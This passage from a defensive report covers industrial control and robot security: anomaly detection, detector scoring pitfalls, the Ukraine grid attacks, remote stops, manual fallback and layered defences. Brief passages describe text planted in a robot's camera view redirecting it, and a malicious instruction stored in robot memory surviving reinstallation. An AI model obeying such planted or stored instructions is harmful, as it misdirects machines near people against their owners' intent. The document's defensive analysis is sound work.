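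Network monitoring suits plants because their traffic is regular. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016) describes traffic that Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues recorded at a large American water utility. One central computer communicated with 106 PLCs and sent them only three kinds of command. Of the signals in the traffic, 91.5% never changed, 5.3% switched between a few fixed values and only 3.2% varied continuously. A new sender or a new kind of command would stand out in such a network, but not in an office network.

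The simplest rules need no statistics. The owner can list the computers allowed to write to a controller and set an alarm for when any other computer tries. Another rule can raise an alarm when anyone changes a program outside planned maintenance, as the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA advise in their Siemens warning. Even Stuxnet was detectable with such rules, because any infected supervisory computer at Natanz requested data from the controllers every five seconds that the normal program never used. Langner believes that anyone who had studied this traffic would have noticed within hours.

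Network monitoring can miss a harmful set point that arrives in an ordinary message from an authorised computer, as would have happened at Oldsmar if an employee typed the setting. It can also miss a controller whose altered program misuses its motors without sending anything unusual to the rest of the network. Conversely, *Towards Selecting Threat Appropriate Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who floods a network with messages, which a detector based on timing recognises easily but one based on the state of the process may not. Some plants therefore combine several detectors, and each one adds its own false alarms.

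### Comparing readings with a model of the process

A physics-based detector predicts the next reading and compares it with the one that arrives. The difference is called the residual. The prediction can come from physical laws or from a model fitted to past data. For a water tank, the physical law is that the level rises by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area of the base.

Suppose a tank has a base of 2 square metres, and 120 litres of water a minute flow in while 80 flow out. The extra 40 litres raise the level by 2 centimetres a minute. The level sensor's readings normally differ from the predicted level by about half a centimetre. Then the sensor sticks at 60 centimetres while the water keeps rising.

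| Minute | True level (cm) | Predicted reading (cm) | Actual reading (cm) | Residual (cm) | Cumulative sum (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 62 | 62 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 64 | 62 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 66 | 62 | 60 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 68 | 62 | 60 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 70 | 62 | 60 | 2 | 5 |

The detector could test each reading separately and raise an alarm when the residual exceeds, say, 3 centimetres. It would then never detect the stuck sensor, because each reading is only 2 centimetres off. A limit of 1.5 centimetres would catch the fault at once, but ordinary noise would sometimes exceed it.

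The cumulative-sum test, usually called CUSUM, adds up small deviations that persist:

new sum = old sum + residual − allowance, or zero if the result is negative

The engineer chooses an allowance a little larger than the usual residual, here 1 centimetre. In normal operation the sum gains half a centimetre and loses one, so it stays near zero. With the stuck sensor it grows by 1 centimetre a minute, so an alarm set at 4 centimetres goes off in the fifth minute. If the tank overflows at 110 centimetres, the operator then has 20 minutes to act.

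#### Tests on a real water system

Urbina and colleagues tried both tests on Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a room-sized treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. One stage adds acid to keep the water's pH, a measure of acidity, close to 7. The researchers sent the PLC a false high pH, so it kept the acid pump running and the water became dangerously acidic. Both tests raised an alarm. In a second experiment, the pump kept running despite commands to stop and reported that it was off. Only the cumulative-sum test detected this.

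The researchers considered these attacks too easy, so they measured how far an attacker who knew the detector could push the process before an alarm sounded, and compared this with the average time between false alarms. The cumulative-sum test limited the harm better on SWaT, on the utility's data and in a simulated power grid. For a water tank in SWaT, it prevented an overflow at a setting that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes. That figure is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

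The pH experiment went less well. No model of the process could indefinitely prevent an attacker from making the water acidic enough to damage the equipment. This took more than five minutes with the best model and less than three with the others. Detection here gives the operator more time, which is useful only if someone or something responds in that time.

In the simulated grid, an ordinary controller that added up past errors brought the frequency back to 60 hertz despite an undetected attack on the equipment it commanded, but one that reacted only to the current error did not. Neither type helped against false sensor readings. If an attacker controls all the sensors and actuators, the readings can match the model perfectly while the real process goes wrong.

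### How researchers scored their detectors

SWaT's builders also published recordings from 51 of its sensors and actuators, covering seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) calls this probably the most used dataset in the field. Most researchers who used it reported an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged readings that belong to an attack) with recall (the share of attack readings the detector flags). A perfect score is 1, and the survey lists results from 0.81 to 0.89.

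These F1 scores are hard to interpret because one attack lasted 598 minutes and all the others less than 30, according to *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021). With one reading a second, the long attack makes up about two thirds of all the attack readings. A detector that found only that attack and raised no false alarms would therefore score about 0.79. The neural network in *Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network* (2018) found 25 of 34 attacks with seven false alarms and scored 0.81. An owner would much prefer the neural network, even though the two scores are almost the same. The 2018 paper warns that F1 rewards detecting long attacks too much.

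A practice called point adjustment made matters worse by inflating detectors' scores. If a detector flags any reading during an attack, the scorer counts all the readings in that attack as detected. The reasoning is that one alarm may be enough for an operator to respond. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the adjustment raises the score for the same alarms from 0.32 to 0.85.

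The adjusted score also rewards guessing. Suppose a detector ignores the data and flags one reading in a hundred at random. A 20-minute attack has 1,200 readings, so the detector will almost certainly flag at least one of them and get credit for the whole attack. If it flags at least one reading in every attack in the SWaT data, its adjusted score is above 0.96. *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) includes a random detector in its comparisons to show this problem.

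Researchers have since proposed replacement measures. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them on six other datasets and found that random guessing scored badly on every measure when it had only one try. With the best of several tries, random guessing also scored highly on some of the new measures, on one of them after only three tries. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor how many versions it ran before choosing the result it advertises. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that the field still has no generally accepted scoring method.

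### From simulators to plants

More recent work has tested whether detectors that do well in the laboratory also do well in a real plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, ran 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real facility that circulates hot liquid sodium. Blakely designed disturbances as an attacker might, applied them to both in the same way, and allowed each detector to flag 0.1% of normal readings. On the simulator, the classical statistical methods detected six of seven disturbances every time at the second of four levels of severity. Detection rates were lower on the real plant's data, by amounts that varied with the detector and the disturbance, and the neural networks did worst.

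These results cover one real facility in steady operation, so they don't show how much performance a particular detector will lose elsewhere. But they do mean that a ranking from a simulator is poor evidence for choosing a product. A plant owner can get better evidence by running two or three candidates on the plant's own recorded data for a few weeks.

A more accurate model of normal operation doesn't always help either. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) describes a case study in which researchers scored how well a detector separated attacks from normal readings. Changing the detector's model lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.45 or raised it to 0.59, depending on what the researchers used as the reference for normal operation. Even a detector that ranks attack readings as the most suspicious can have its alarm limit in the wrong place.

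### Why a 0.1% false-alarm rate is high

A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so Blakely's limit of 0.1% would still allow about 86 false alarms a day, or one every 17 minutes. At that rate, a site with 50 such detectors would get more than 4,000 a day.

The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate, meaning how often attacks happen. According to *SRLR* (2025), which presents a method for recovering a PLC's control logic from its data, attacks make up 12.14% of the readings in SWaT's test data. The table compares SWaT with an invented plant that has one ten-minute attack a year. In both cases the detector flags 90% of attack readings and 0.1% of normal ones.

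| | SWaT test data | Invented plant, one year |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 449,919 | 31,536,000 |
| Readings during attacks | 54,620 | 600 |
| Correctly flagged | 49,158 | 540 |
| Falsely flagged | 395 | 31,535 |
| Share of flagged readings that are real | 99% | 2% |

A detector can perform very well on test data but be nearly useless in the plant if it raises so many false alarms that operators ignore them long before an attack. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI systems distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. They want owners to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events.

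Operators may face fewer than 86 interruptions a day, because false alarms tend to cluster. If a pump starts roughly and the detector flags ten readings in a row, the operator sees one event. Urbina and colleagues prefer to report the average time between false alarms, a figure an operator can judge, because a low false-alarm percentage can mislead when attacks are rare and because some tests, such as the cumulative sum, do not produce a decision at fixed intervals.

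Owners can reduce false alarms by requiring two different detectors to agree. If each independently flags 0.1% of readings by mistake, both will falsely flag the same reading about once in a million readings, or once every 12 days at one reading per second. Detectors are rarely fully independent, since a storm or a restart can disturb both. The rule also misses any attack that only one of them can detect, so it suits alarms that stop a machine better than alarms that only prompt someone to check.

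A short trial cannot show that a detector has a low false-alarm rate. If the detector raises no false alarms in eight hours, its true rate could still be as high as nine a day, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one a week takes at least three weeks of normal operation with no false alarms.

### Machines that rarely repeat themselves

An AI-controlled robot's behaviour is much less repetitive than a water utility's, so a detector that learns what the robot usually does will either raise many false alarms or flag almost nothing.

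Physics-based detection should carry over better, because it doesn't need the commands to repeat. It predicts how the body will respond to each command. If the wheels turn at a rate that should move the robot 1 metre and its laser scanner shows no movement, something is wrong, whatever route the robot is taking. The model must account for the load, though. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms that picks up a 5-kilogram box accelerates a third less for the same force, so every lift would look like a fault unless the robot estimates the weight first.

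Feng and colleagues note that false laser or satellite-position readings can cause unsafe movements without triggering any high-level check, and they recommend testing planned actions against physical limits while the robot is running. Comparing laser and camera data might also have exposed the false readings that misled Dorzhiev's simulated robot. There is less evidence that detection works in robots than in industrial plants, and a rate measured on a water tank may not hold for a walking robot.

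A planted instruction is harder to detect. If a sign sends a robot to the wrong bay, the motors still move as the model predicts, so the residual stays at zero. The owner can only catch this by comparing the robot's actions with its job. In a warehouse, a conventional program can check whether the robot is heading for the bay on its work order, because the job is written down in a form the program can compare. A home robot that takes spoken requests may have no such record.

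Some of a robot's behaviour is as regular as a pumping station's. For example, only certain components should ever command the motors, so a new sender on the internal message bus should trigger an alarm whatever the robot's task. The owner has to record this normal pattern while the robot is free of intruders, or the detector will learn an intruder's messages as normal. The owner also needs to check the pattern again after each update to the AI model.

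#### Safe operating bounds

CISA and its partners advise owners to set safe operating bounds for equipment, which can reveal a drifting or altered AI model as well as an attack. Owners can set a bound if they know what is acceptable, even if they don't know what is usual. At the Risevatnet dam, a simple alarm for a flow far above the required minimum could have alerted staff to the open valve within minutes instead of four hours. For a robot, the bounds might cover its speed, the area it may enter and the number of jobs it can plausibly finish in an hour.

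An alarm should trigger before a reading reaches the interlock's limit. If a cut-out stops an arm at 1 metre a second, an alarm at 0.9 can show that the arm keeps approaching that speed before the cut-out has to stop it.

In the agencies' example, an AI system reads plant data and recommends when to take equipment out of service. A simple statistical check flags recommendations that lie far from the usual range, and operators see the result on their normal screens. The number of false alarms depends on how often the AI system makes decisions. A common rule flags values more than three standard deviations from the average, which happens by chance about 0.27% of the time if the values follow a bell curve. That is about one false alarm a year for a system that makes one recommendation a day, but more than 2,000 a day for a planner that decides ten times a second.

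#### Independent sensors

An independent sensor reports over a path that the controller cannot alter. When the acid pump in SWaT was running but its reported status was off, a current meter clamped around its power cable and wired to a separate display would have shown that it was running. In a warehouse, fixed cameras on their own network can check each robot's reported position. Two sensors connected to the same PLC are not independent, even if they are of different types, because whoever controls the PLC controls both readings.

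Urbina and colleagues found some support for comparing signals. On the water utility's data, detectors that modelled two closely related signals together limited an attacker more than detectors that modelled each alone, assuming the attacker could falsify only one. Extra sensors cost money, and they also drift and fail. If two sensors disagree, the operator knows that something is wrong but not which one to believe, so it helps to decide in advance which reading to check by hand.

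#### A separate record of what the AI did

CISA and its partners want owners to keep timestamped logs of an AI system's inputs and outputs, under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. If the AI model shares the operator's login, an investigator can't tell whether a person or the model opened a valve. Investigators also need the inputs because the separate identity doesn't show who influenced the model. For a robot, each entry should also include the model version, the command that reached the motors and the movement the sensors measured.

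The record has to be kept where the machine can add to it but not change it. In Poland, where several sites lost their logs, investigators relied partly on the mobile company's records, which the attackers could not reach.

A complete record can be large. A planner that works ten times a second produces 864,000 plans a day. At 1 kilobyte each, the plans take up less than a gigabyte, but saving a 100-kilobyte picture with each one adds 86 gigabytes. An owner might keep the pictures for a few days and the text, commands and measurements for a year or more. Intruders were inside the larger Polish heat company's network as early as March 2025, nine months before the attack, so a log of only the last 30 days would not have shown how they first got in.

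## Stopping a hijacked machine and running without it

An alarm helps only if someone can act on it in time. Once an attacker commands a machine, its owner can still stop it, cut the attacker's connection, run the process some other way and reload trusted software. Electricity companies in Ukraine have had to do most of this during attacks. In 2015 their staff could see the problem on their screens but could not stop it.

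### Ukraine, December 2015

The intruders got in more than six months earlier, when office workers opened email attachments that installed malware. The intruders then collected passwords and used them to log in to the control networks through a VPN that required no other authentication.

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December, operators at three regional distributors watched cursors move across their screens and open circuit breakers at one substation after another. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the intruders had locked the operators out and changed their passwords. About 225,000 customers lost power. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from E-ISAC, an information-sharing body for North American utilities, and SANS, a security training institute, gives a count of at least 27 disconnected substations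 but describes that figure as too low. It also reports that one of the three companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30.

The intruders had also prepared to hinder the recovery. They ruined the small converters that passed the control room's commands to the substation equipment by overwriting their firmware, so an operator who regained a workstation still couldn't have closed a breaker from it. They also wiped computers, flooded a call centre with thousands of phone calls, and switched off at least one company's backup power supplies through their remote management page.

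But the breakers still worked, so crews could close them by hand. Kyivoblenergo's substations were back after three hours, and the blackout lasted less than six hours in most places. Remote control took much longer to restore. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, based on interviews with the companies' staff, found that all three were still running under constraints after the power was back. Sobczak and Behr report that the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode.

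Temperatures that day rose above 10°C in much of the country, and hospitals had generators. The same few hours without power would have been more dangerous in a normal Ukrainian December.

E-ISAC and SANS suggest restricting each workstation to one part of the grid, which some control software can do. This would have limited the damage, because an intruder at one workstation could have blacked out only that part. An intruder might then bypass the workstation and send commands directly, but this is harder if the equipment checks who sent them.

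### Kyiv, December 2016

A year later, at 11:53 p.m. on 17 December 2016, the Pivnichna transmission substation near Kyiv went offline and part of the city lost power. C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017) reports that power was restored at 1:05 a.m., 72 minutes later. This time the attackers had only deactivated the substation's remote terminal units, which made the repair easier.

Attackers opened the breakers themselves in 2015, but the malware linked to the 2016 attack, known as Industroyer or Crashoverride, needed no human involvement once in place. Researchers at UC Santa Cruz (2024) found this by running it in a simulated control room and substation. According to E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017), the malware had preset activation dates of 17 and 20 December and a program that would erase files an hour or two later. Cutting the attackers' connection on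 the evening of the 17th would therefore not have stopped it. If staff had missed a copy, it could have run again on the 20th, two days after the power came back.

Dragos stated that this malware caused the outage, and ESET thought it highly probable. E-ISAC and SANS rated the link only "possibly true" because Ukrenergo, the grid operator, had not confirmed finding the malware on its systems. They thought, however, that the malware's functions matched what happened.

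The malware also included a tool for disabling protective relays, which cut off excessive current before equipment burns out. Joe Slowik of Dragos argued in 2019 that the real purpose of the attack was to damage equipment. Staff would hurry to restore power after the blackout, and current would then flow through equipment without overcurrent protection. According to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*, Slowik thought the outage could have lasted months if equipment had been damaged. The tool failed because of errors in its code.

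This account of the attackers' aim is an inference from the order of the steps. Dragos calls it the most likely intention but accepts that other safeguards might have prevented damage anyway. The reports that E-ISAC and SANS reviewed did not establish whether the targeted relays were installed at the substation or within the malware's reach. Siemens, which made the relays, had issued a fix for the flaw in 2015.

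Owners can act on this possibility without settling the question. Before they restart equipment after an attack, someone should test its protective devices on site without using the compromised network. This slows restoration, so it helps to know in advance which few devices matter most.

SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Used OT Attack to Disrupt Power in Ukraine* reports that Sandworm caused another power outage in Ukraine in October 2022, during mass missile strikes.

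### Which hazards people can stop

An operator who is already watching a screen might take ten seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and press a stop button. Whether that is fast enough depends on the time available, which is the machine's distance from doing harm divided by the speed at which it can get there.

| Hazard | Distance left | Speed | Time until harm | Movement in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
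| Water tank filling normally | 40 cm | 2 cm a minute | 20 minutes | 0.3 cm |
| Same tank, attacker shuts the outlet | 40 cm | 6 cm a minute | 6 min 40 s | 1 cm |
| Warehouse robot driving towards a person | 6 m | 1.5 m a second | 4 seconds | 15 m |
| Car approaching a queue | 50 m | 25 m a second | 2 seconds | 250 m |
| Robot arm near a person | 0.5 m | 1 m a second | 0.5 seconds | 10 m |

A robot arm bolted to the floor can sweep through everything within its reach several times in ten seconds.

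The second row uses the same tank as the first, with 120 litres a minute flowing in and nothing flowing out. An owner should always use the fastest rate the equipment can produce, because an attacker won't keep to the usual one.

Ten seconds is also optimistic. The full response time includes the detector's delay and the time it takes to notice the alarm, decide what to do, reach a working control and stop the machine. For the tank, a detector that needs five minutes leaves an operator on site plenty of time. If the pumping station has no staff and the nearest technician is half an hour's drive away, the response takes 35 minutes, but the tank overflows after 20. The operators in Ukraine were at their desks but could no longer control the equipment from there.

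A reasonable rule is to rely on a person only if the time until harm is at least five times the expected response time. If people respond in ten seconds, they can be responsible for hazards that take about a minute or more to develop. Faster hazards need an interlock or a backup controller. By this rule, a staffed waterworks can rely on its operators to handle an overflow, but a person should not be the only protection against a moving robot.

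Defenders have until harm occurs to respond, which may be long after the attacker's command. A breaker opens in a fraction of a second, so nobody could have prevented the Ukrainian blackouts by watching for them. But the harm from a blackout builds up over hours as homes cool, which gave the crews time to prevent most of it.

Owners can also slow a hazard down. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. They recommend points at which a person has to intervene if the AI is changing a controller's program. A conventional program could also limit how quickly the model may change a set point. If the limit is 1% of the operating range per hour, a hostile change of 10% of the range takes ten hours, and an operator who looks at the screen once a shift would probably catch it. This limit only suits processes that never need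 rapid adjustment, so it would not work for a robot's movements.

### Machines that cannot simply be switched off

A walking humanoid, a car in traffic and a drone have to reach a safe state before anyone cuts their power, and each needs different parts to keep working until then.

| Machine | If the power is cut | Safer state | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | It falls | Kneeling or sitting, then switched off | Leg motors, balance sensors |
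| Car in traffic | It coasts, or stops in its lane | Parked off the road | Brakes, steering, a view of the next lane |
| Drone | It drops | On clear ground with the rotors stopped | Rotors, balance and height sensors |

If a 50-kilogram humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, it releases about 340 joules, nearly 70 times the energy of a 10-kilogram arm moving at 1 metre a second. So the robot should kneel before it loses power, and a simple balance controller, separate from the AI model, should be able to make it do so.

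An attacker who has only misled the AI model cannot stop the robot from kneeling, but one who commands the leg motors can. In that case, letting the robot fall is safer than letting it attack. The stop function could start the kneeling movement and cut the power if a separate sensor does not confirm it within, say, two seconds. A robot running at 2 metres a second would cover 4 metres in that time, so people who work near it need to keep farther away than that or have a button that cuts the power immediately.

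Braking hard is not always the safest response for a car. At 25 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 39 metres. If the driver behind brakes equally hard but takes 1.5 seconds to react, the cars must be at least 37.5 metres apart to avoid a crash. Braking at 2 m/s² gives the traffic behind more time to react, but the car travels 156 metres over 12.5 seconds and still has to find somewhere to pull over. A backup controller therefore needs to be able to brake both ways, and should brake hard only for an obstacle ahead.

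A 2-kilogram drone that loses power at 50 metres hits the ground after about 3.2 seconds with 980 joules of energy, ignoring air resistance. If it descends at 2 metres a second, it takes 25 seconds and lands with 4 joules. Many drones can also fly back to their starting point, but they need to know where they are, and an attacker may be falsifying their satellite position. Landing straight down depends on fewer sensors but can put the drone on a road or in a lake, so the operator should choose routes with safe ground beneath them. Hovering only delays the descent until the battery runs out.

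### Remote stop functions

A stop button on the machine is useless if nobody is near it, so owners of drones, vehicles and unstaffed plants often want to stop them from a distance. But a remote stop is also a control interface, and an attacker who can send the stop command has taken over the machine. In Ukraine, the attackers used the remote management of the backup power supplies against the companies that relied on them.

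A designer can limit what an attacker gains by stealing the stop key. The stop channel should accept only a command that moves the machine to its safe state, so that the attacker can't use it to steer the machine or change its software. Restarting should require someone at the machine. The stop function also needs its own key and receiver. If it runs through the same app or cloud account as normal control, anyone who takes over the account can disable the stop function. For a humanoid, the command should trigger the kneeling movement, because an attacker who could cut its power remotely could make it fall on someone.

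An attacker can also block the stop command, for example by jamming the radio. The usual defence is a heartbeat, a short authenticated message that the control station sends continuously. The machine stops if the messages stop arriving, so jamming the radio also stops the machine.

A robot that stops when it loses messages from its station will sometimes stop unnecessarily. Suppose the station sends ten messages a second, the radio link loses 1% of them at random, and the robot stops after three losses in a row. The chance of three consecutive losses is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. At 864,000 messages a day, each robot would make nearly one false stop a day. Waiting for five losses reduces this to about one in 32 years, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second then travels 0.3 metres farther before it starts to stop. Real interference comes in bursts, so false stops would be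 more frequent than this, and the owner has to measure them on site.

If one command can halt every delivery vehicle in a city, anyone who steals its key can block the streets. The owner could let one operator stop a single vehicle or district, and require two people to stop the whole fleet. Waiting for a second person would take too long for hazards that develop in seconds, but the vehicles' own interlocks have to handle those anyway. A remote stop makes sense as a second line of protection for machines that nobody can reach quickly, while a pump in a staffed building may be safer without one.

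### Disconnecting, and working by hand

Once the machine is safe, the owner has to keep the attacker from commanding it again. On 28 July 2026, CISA (2026) and its Australian counterpart published advice on isolating vital systems as part of the CI Fortify initiative. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* explains that this means disconnecting from third parties and operating without reliable telecommunications, internet access or vendors. Operators' isolation plans have to work "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

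This standard is hard to meet for machines that get their instructions from a model in a data centre, because disconnecting them also stops them. To keep them running, their owner needs a smaller model that runs on site, a conventional program, or people who can do the work. It also helps to decide beforehand who may order the disconnection, because a night operator who has to wake a manager first may lose an hour.

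#### Falling back to a conventional program

CISA and its partners want owners to plan how to bypass or replace an AI system. Bypassing it is easiest where the AI only adjusts the set points of an ordinary PLC. Staff switch off the AI's access and load fixed set points, and the PLC works as it did before the AI was installed. The plant keeps running, though it may use more energy or produce less.

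The fixed values can become wrong as the plant changes, for example when a waterworks adds a second tank, so the owner should run the plant on them for a few hours every few months. The attacker may also have altered the fallback program, which is a reason to load it from a copy kept off the network. In a warehouse, robots might fall back to driving slowly along marked routes, without a language model to interpret requests.

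#### Keeping the skill

Manual operation depends on staff who still know how to run the equipment. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when the AI fails, and may overlook safety information that the AI has missed. They suggest teaching staff to check the AI's output against other sources, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

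Ukraine's crews may have had an advantage here because frequent power cuts had given them practice. Automation seems to have attracted the attackers. E-ISAC and SANS think the three distributors were interesting targets because operators could open breakers remotely at many substations, and the head of Ukrenergo said the Pivnichna substation was one of the company's most automated.

An exercise should test whether there are enough people as well as whether they know what to do. In Maroochy Shire, workers running the pumps by hand could not keep up. Suppose a utility has 40 pumping stations, and each needs a visit every eight hours that takes half an hour including the drive. That is 20 hours of work per eight-hour shift, so three people have to be on duty at all times. Over a week they would have 63 shifts to fill, which takes 13 people working five shifts each. A utility with six field workers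 could manage for a few days but not for months.

The Washington Times (2025) quotes an advisory in which US agencies tell owners to routinely test backups, fail-safes and standby systems, so that staff can operate safely by hand. The tests should also cover the information staff need to do this. In a warehouse where robots choose where to store each crate, the locations may be recorded only in the fleet software. Workers can't find the crates without them, so the owner should save a copy of the locations every day on a computer outside the robots' network.

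### Restoring software that can be trusted

The smaller Polish heating plant began recovering while the attackers were still in its network, because it had saved copies of its controllers' programs. E-ISAC and SANS recommend keeping such copies off the network, together with digital fingerprints that show whether anyone has changed them. They also recommend holding spare devices. The ruined converters in Ukraine had to be replaced, and a backup can only be loaded onto a working device.

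During restoration, it makes sense to check the interlocks and protective relays first, then reload the controllers, followed by the operators' computers, and reconnect the AI system and remote access last. E-ISAC and SANS warn that the restoration may be only temporary if the defenders have not found every copy of the malware. Staff also need to copy the logs before they reset anything, or they may erase the evidence of how the intruder got in.

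A robot has more to restore than a PLC, because its AI model, standing instructions and long-term memory can all affect what it does. If an attacker got the robot to save a malicious instruction in its memory, reinstalling the software will not remove it if the robot then downloads the same memory from its maker's cloud. The owner should start with an empty memory or check the saved entries before restoring them.

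#### When the whole fleet has the same flaw

Recovery is harder when every robot has the weakness that let the attacker in. A trusted copy of the old software still contains the flaw, so a restored robot can be hijacked again as soon as it rejoins the others. The owner has to close the channel the attacker used first, for example by switching off Bluetooth, and keep restored robots away from the rest until the maker supplies a fix.

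The maker could send that fix to all the robots over the network within hours. But if the attacker has taken over the update system, or replaced the part of each robot that checks signatures, nobody can trust an update sent this way, and technicians have to reload each robot by cable. At 40 minutes each, 300 robots take 200 hours of work, so four technicians would need more than six working days. The owner can get the most important jobs running sooner by deciding beforehand which 30 robots do them, so that those are reloaded first.

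Buying machines from two makers protects half the fleet from a flaw in one make, but not from a flaw in something both makes share. In the 2015 attack in Ukraine, the three power distributors used three different control systems. The intruders still blacked out all three, using ordinary operator functions and attacking the Windows computers and converters that the companies had in common. Two makes of robot with the same wireless chip or cloud provider may likewise fail together. Two makes also need two sets of spare parts and two kinds of training, so a small site may do better to keep a few simple machines that need no network, such as hand-steered forklifts, and staff who can drive them.

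## Choosing a combination of defences and testing it

Few sites can install every defence at once, and each one takes working time as well as money. The table compares the five main kinds.

| Defence | What it stops | What it assumes | How it fails | Cost in lost work | Fit with AI-controlled machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command authentication | Commands from strangers' devices | Keys are secret, and computers that hold them are clean | An attacker takes over a computer with a key | Expired certificates, replacement keys | Good for links and updates, useless against text that the model reads |
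| Segmentation | Movement from one network to the next | Someone knows every connection | A forgotten modem, or a hijacked firewall | Slower repairs and remote support | Weaker where a cloud model has to send commands |
| Interlocks | Any movement past a fixed limit | The limit is right, and nobody can change it remotely | An attacker rewrites the limit or does harm within it | Slower operation, false stops | Very good, but harder for machines that fall when they stop |
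| Anomaly detection | Nothing directly, but it warns staff | Honest data, and someone who can respond in time | False readings, or too many false alarms | Time spent checking alarms | Good for physical movement, poor for unusual plans |
| Manual fallback | Long outages | Intact equipment and enough trained staff | Harm comes too fast, or the work is too much | Regular drills, lower output during an attack | Poor where only the software knows the job |

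The right order for adding defences depends on the machine. A staffed waterworks should first take any controller off the internet, because that costs little and shuts out most casual intruders. For robots that work near people, independent interlocks should come first, because they act within a fraction of a second and work however the attacker got in.

### Checking the comparison against real attacks

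The next table marks where each defence worked, was absent or was bypassed. A dash means that published accounts are too thin to judge.

| Incident | Authentication | Segmentation | Interlocks | Detection | Manual fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire, 2000 | Absent | – | – | Absent, then worked | Too few workers |
| Natanz, from about 2007 | – | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | – |
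| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Bypassed | Bypassed | – | Absent | Worked |
| Saudi refinery, 2017 | – | Bypassed | Worked, through the attackers' error | Absent | – |
| Lviv, 2024 | Absent | Bypassed | – | – | – |
| Risevatnet dam, 2025 | Bypassed | Absent | – | Absent | – |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | Bypassed | Bypassed | – | Absent | Worked, with saved programs |
| American water utilities, July 2026 | Absent | Absent | – | – | Worked in some towns |

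At Natanz, Stuxnet probably crossed into an isolated network on removable drives. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) still treats such drives as a significant route into isolated systems. The malware's pressure attack took over the controllers meant to protect the centrifuges, so the interlock column is also marked "bypassed".

Segmentation did not clearly succeed in any of the eight cases, but this is weak evidence against its value, because the intrusions it stops are seldom reported. The same reporting bias favours manual fallback, because operators use it only after an attack has succeeded, and a utility has good reason to announce that its customers noticed nothing.

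The dashes under interlocks have a similar explanation. Investigators of these attacks wrote mostly about networks and malware, and they had nothing to report about a relief valve that never had to open.

The eight incidents are a small and selected sample, because many victims never publish what happened and some never find out that they were attacked. None of the eight machines took its commands from a trained model. The incidents are therefore useful for learning how a defence can fail, but not for estimating how likely it is to fail.

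### A warehouse with 50 robots

In an example warehouse, 50 mobile robots carry 1,000 crates an hour. Each robot has an AI model that plans its route from the assigned job and camera images. The vendor's cloud service assigns the jobs and sends software updates. People share some of the aisles with the robots.

Now imagine 1,000 attempts to hijack these robots, over however many years that takes. All the numbers below are invented, because nobody has published real ones. They assume that:

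- Authentication stops 95% of strangers' devices and half of stolen logins.
- Segmentation stops half of the remaining strangers and 90% of the remaining stolen logins.
- The interlocks, a scanner and a speed monitor on separate hardware, fail to prevent an injury in 2% of the attempts that reach them.

| Route | Attempts | Left after authentication | Left after segmentation | Could injure someone despite interlocks |
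|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's device within radio range | 600 | 30 | 15 | 0.3 |
| A stolen office or contractor login | 300 | 150 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Text planted where the cameras will read it | 90 | 90 | 90 | 1.8 |
| The vendor's cloud service | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 130 | 2.6 |

Planted text gets past the first two layers because it arrives through the robot's own camera. Commands from a hijacked cloud service also get past them because they carry valid keys and the firewall has to let the service in.

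The interlocks prevent nearly all injuries, but in 130 cases the attacker still controls at least one robot within its safe limits and can block an aisle or deliver crates to the wrong bay. A conventional program can detect this by comparing each robot's position with its job. If it catches 80% of these cases within ten minutes, 26 go unnoticed for longer. Even in ten minutes, a hijacked fleet can misplace about 170 crates.

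If reloading a robot takes 40 minutes, four technicians need more than eight hours for the whole fleet. The manual fallback determines how much work continues during that time. Ten people who each move 25 crates an hour can do a quarter of the robots' work.

The interlocks also reduce output on ordinary days. If the robots have to halve their speed on a fifth of each route because people walk there, every trip takes 20% longer, and the fleet moves about 830 crates an hour instead of 1,000. False stops matter much less, since one two-minute stop per robot per day takes up about 0.2% of a 16-hour working day. The owner could recover most of the lost output by giving people and robots separate aisles, which would also make the interlocks less critical.

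#### When layers share a weakness

Suppose the vendor can change the scanner's limits through the same cloud service that assigns the jobs. Anyone who takes over the service can then also switch off the interlocks, so all ten cloud attempts could injure someone. The total rises from 2.6 to 12.4.

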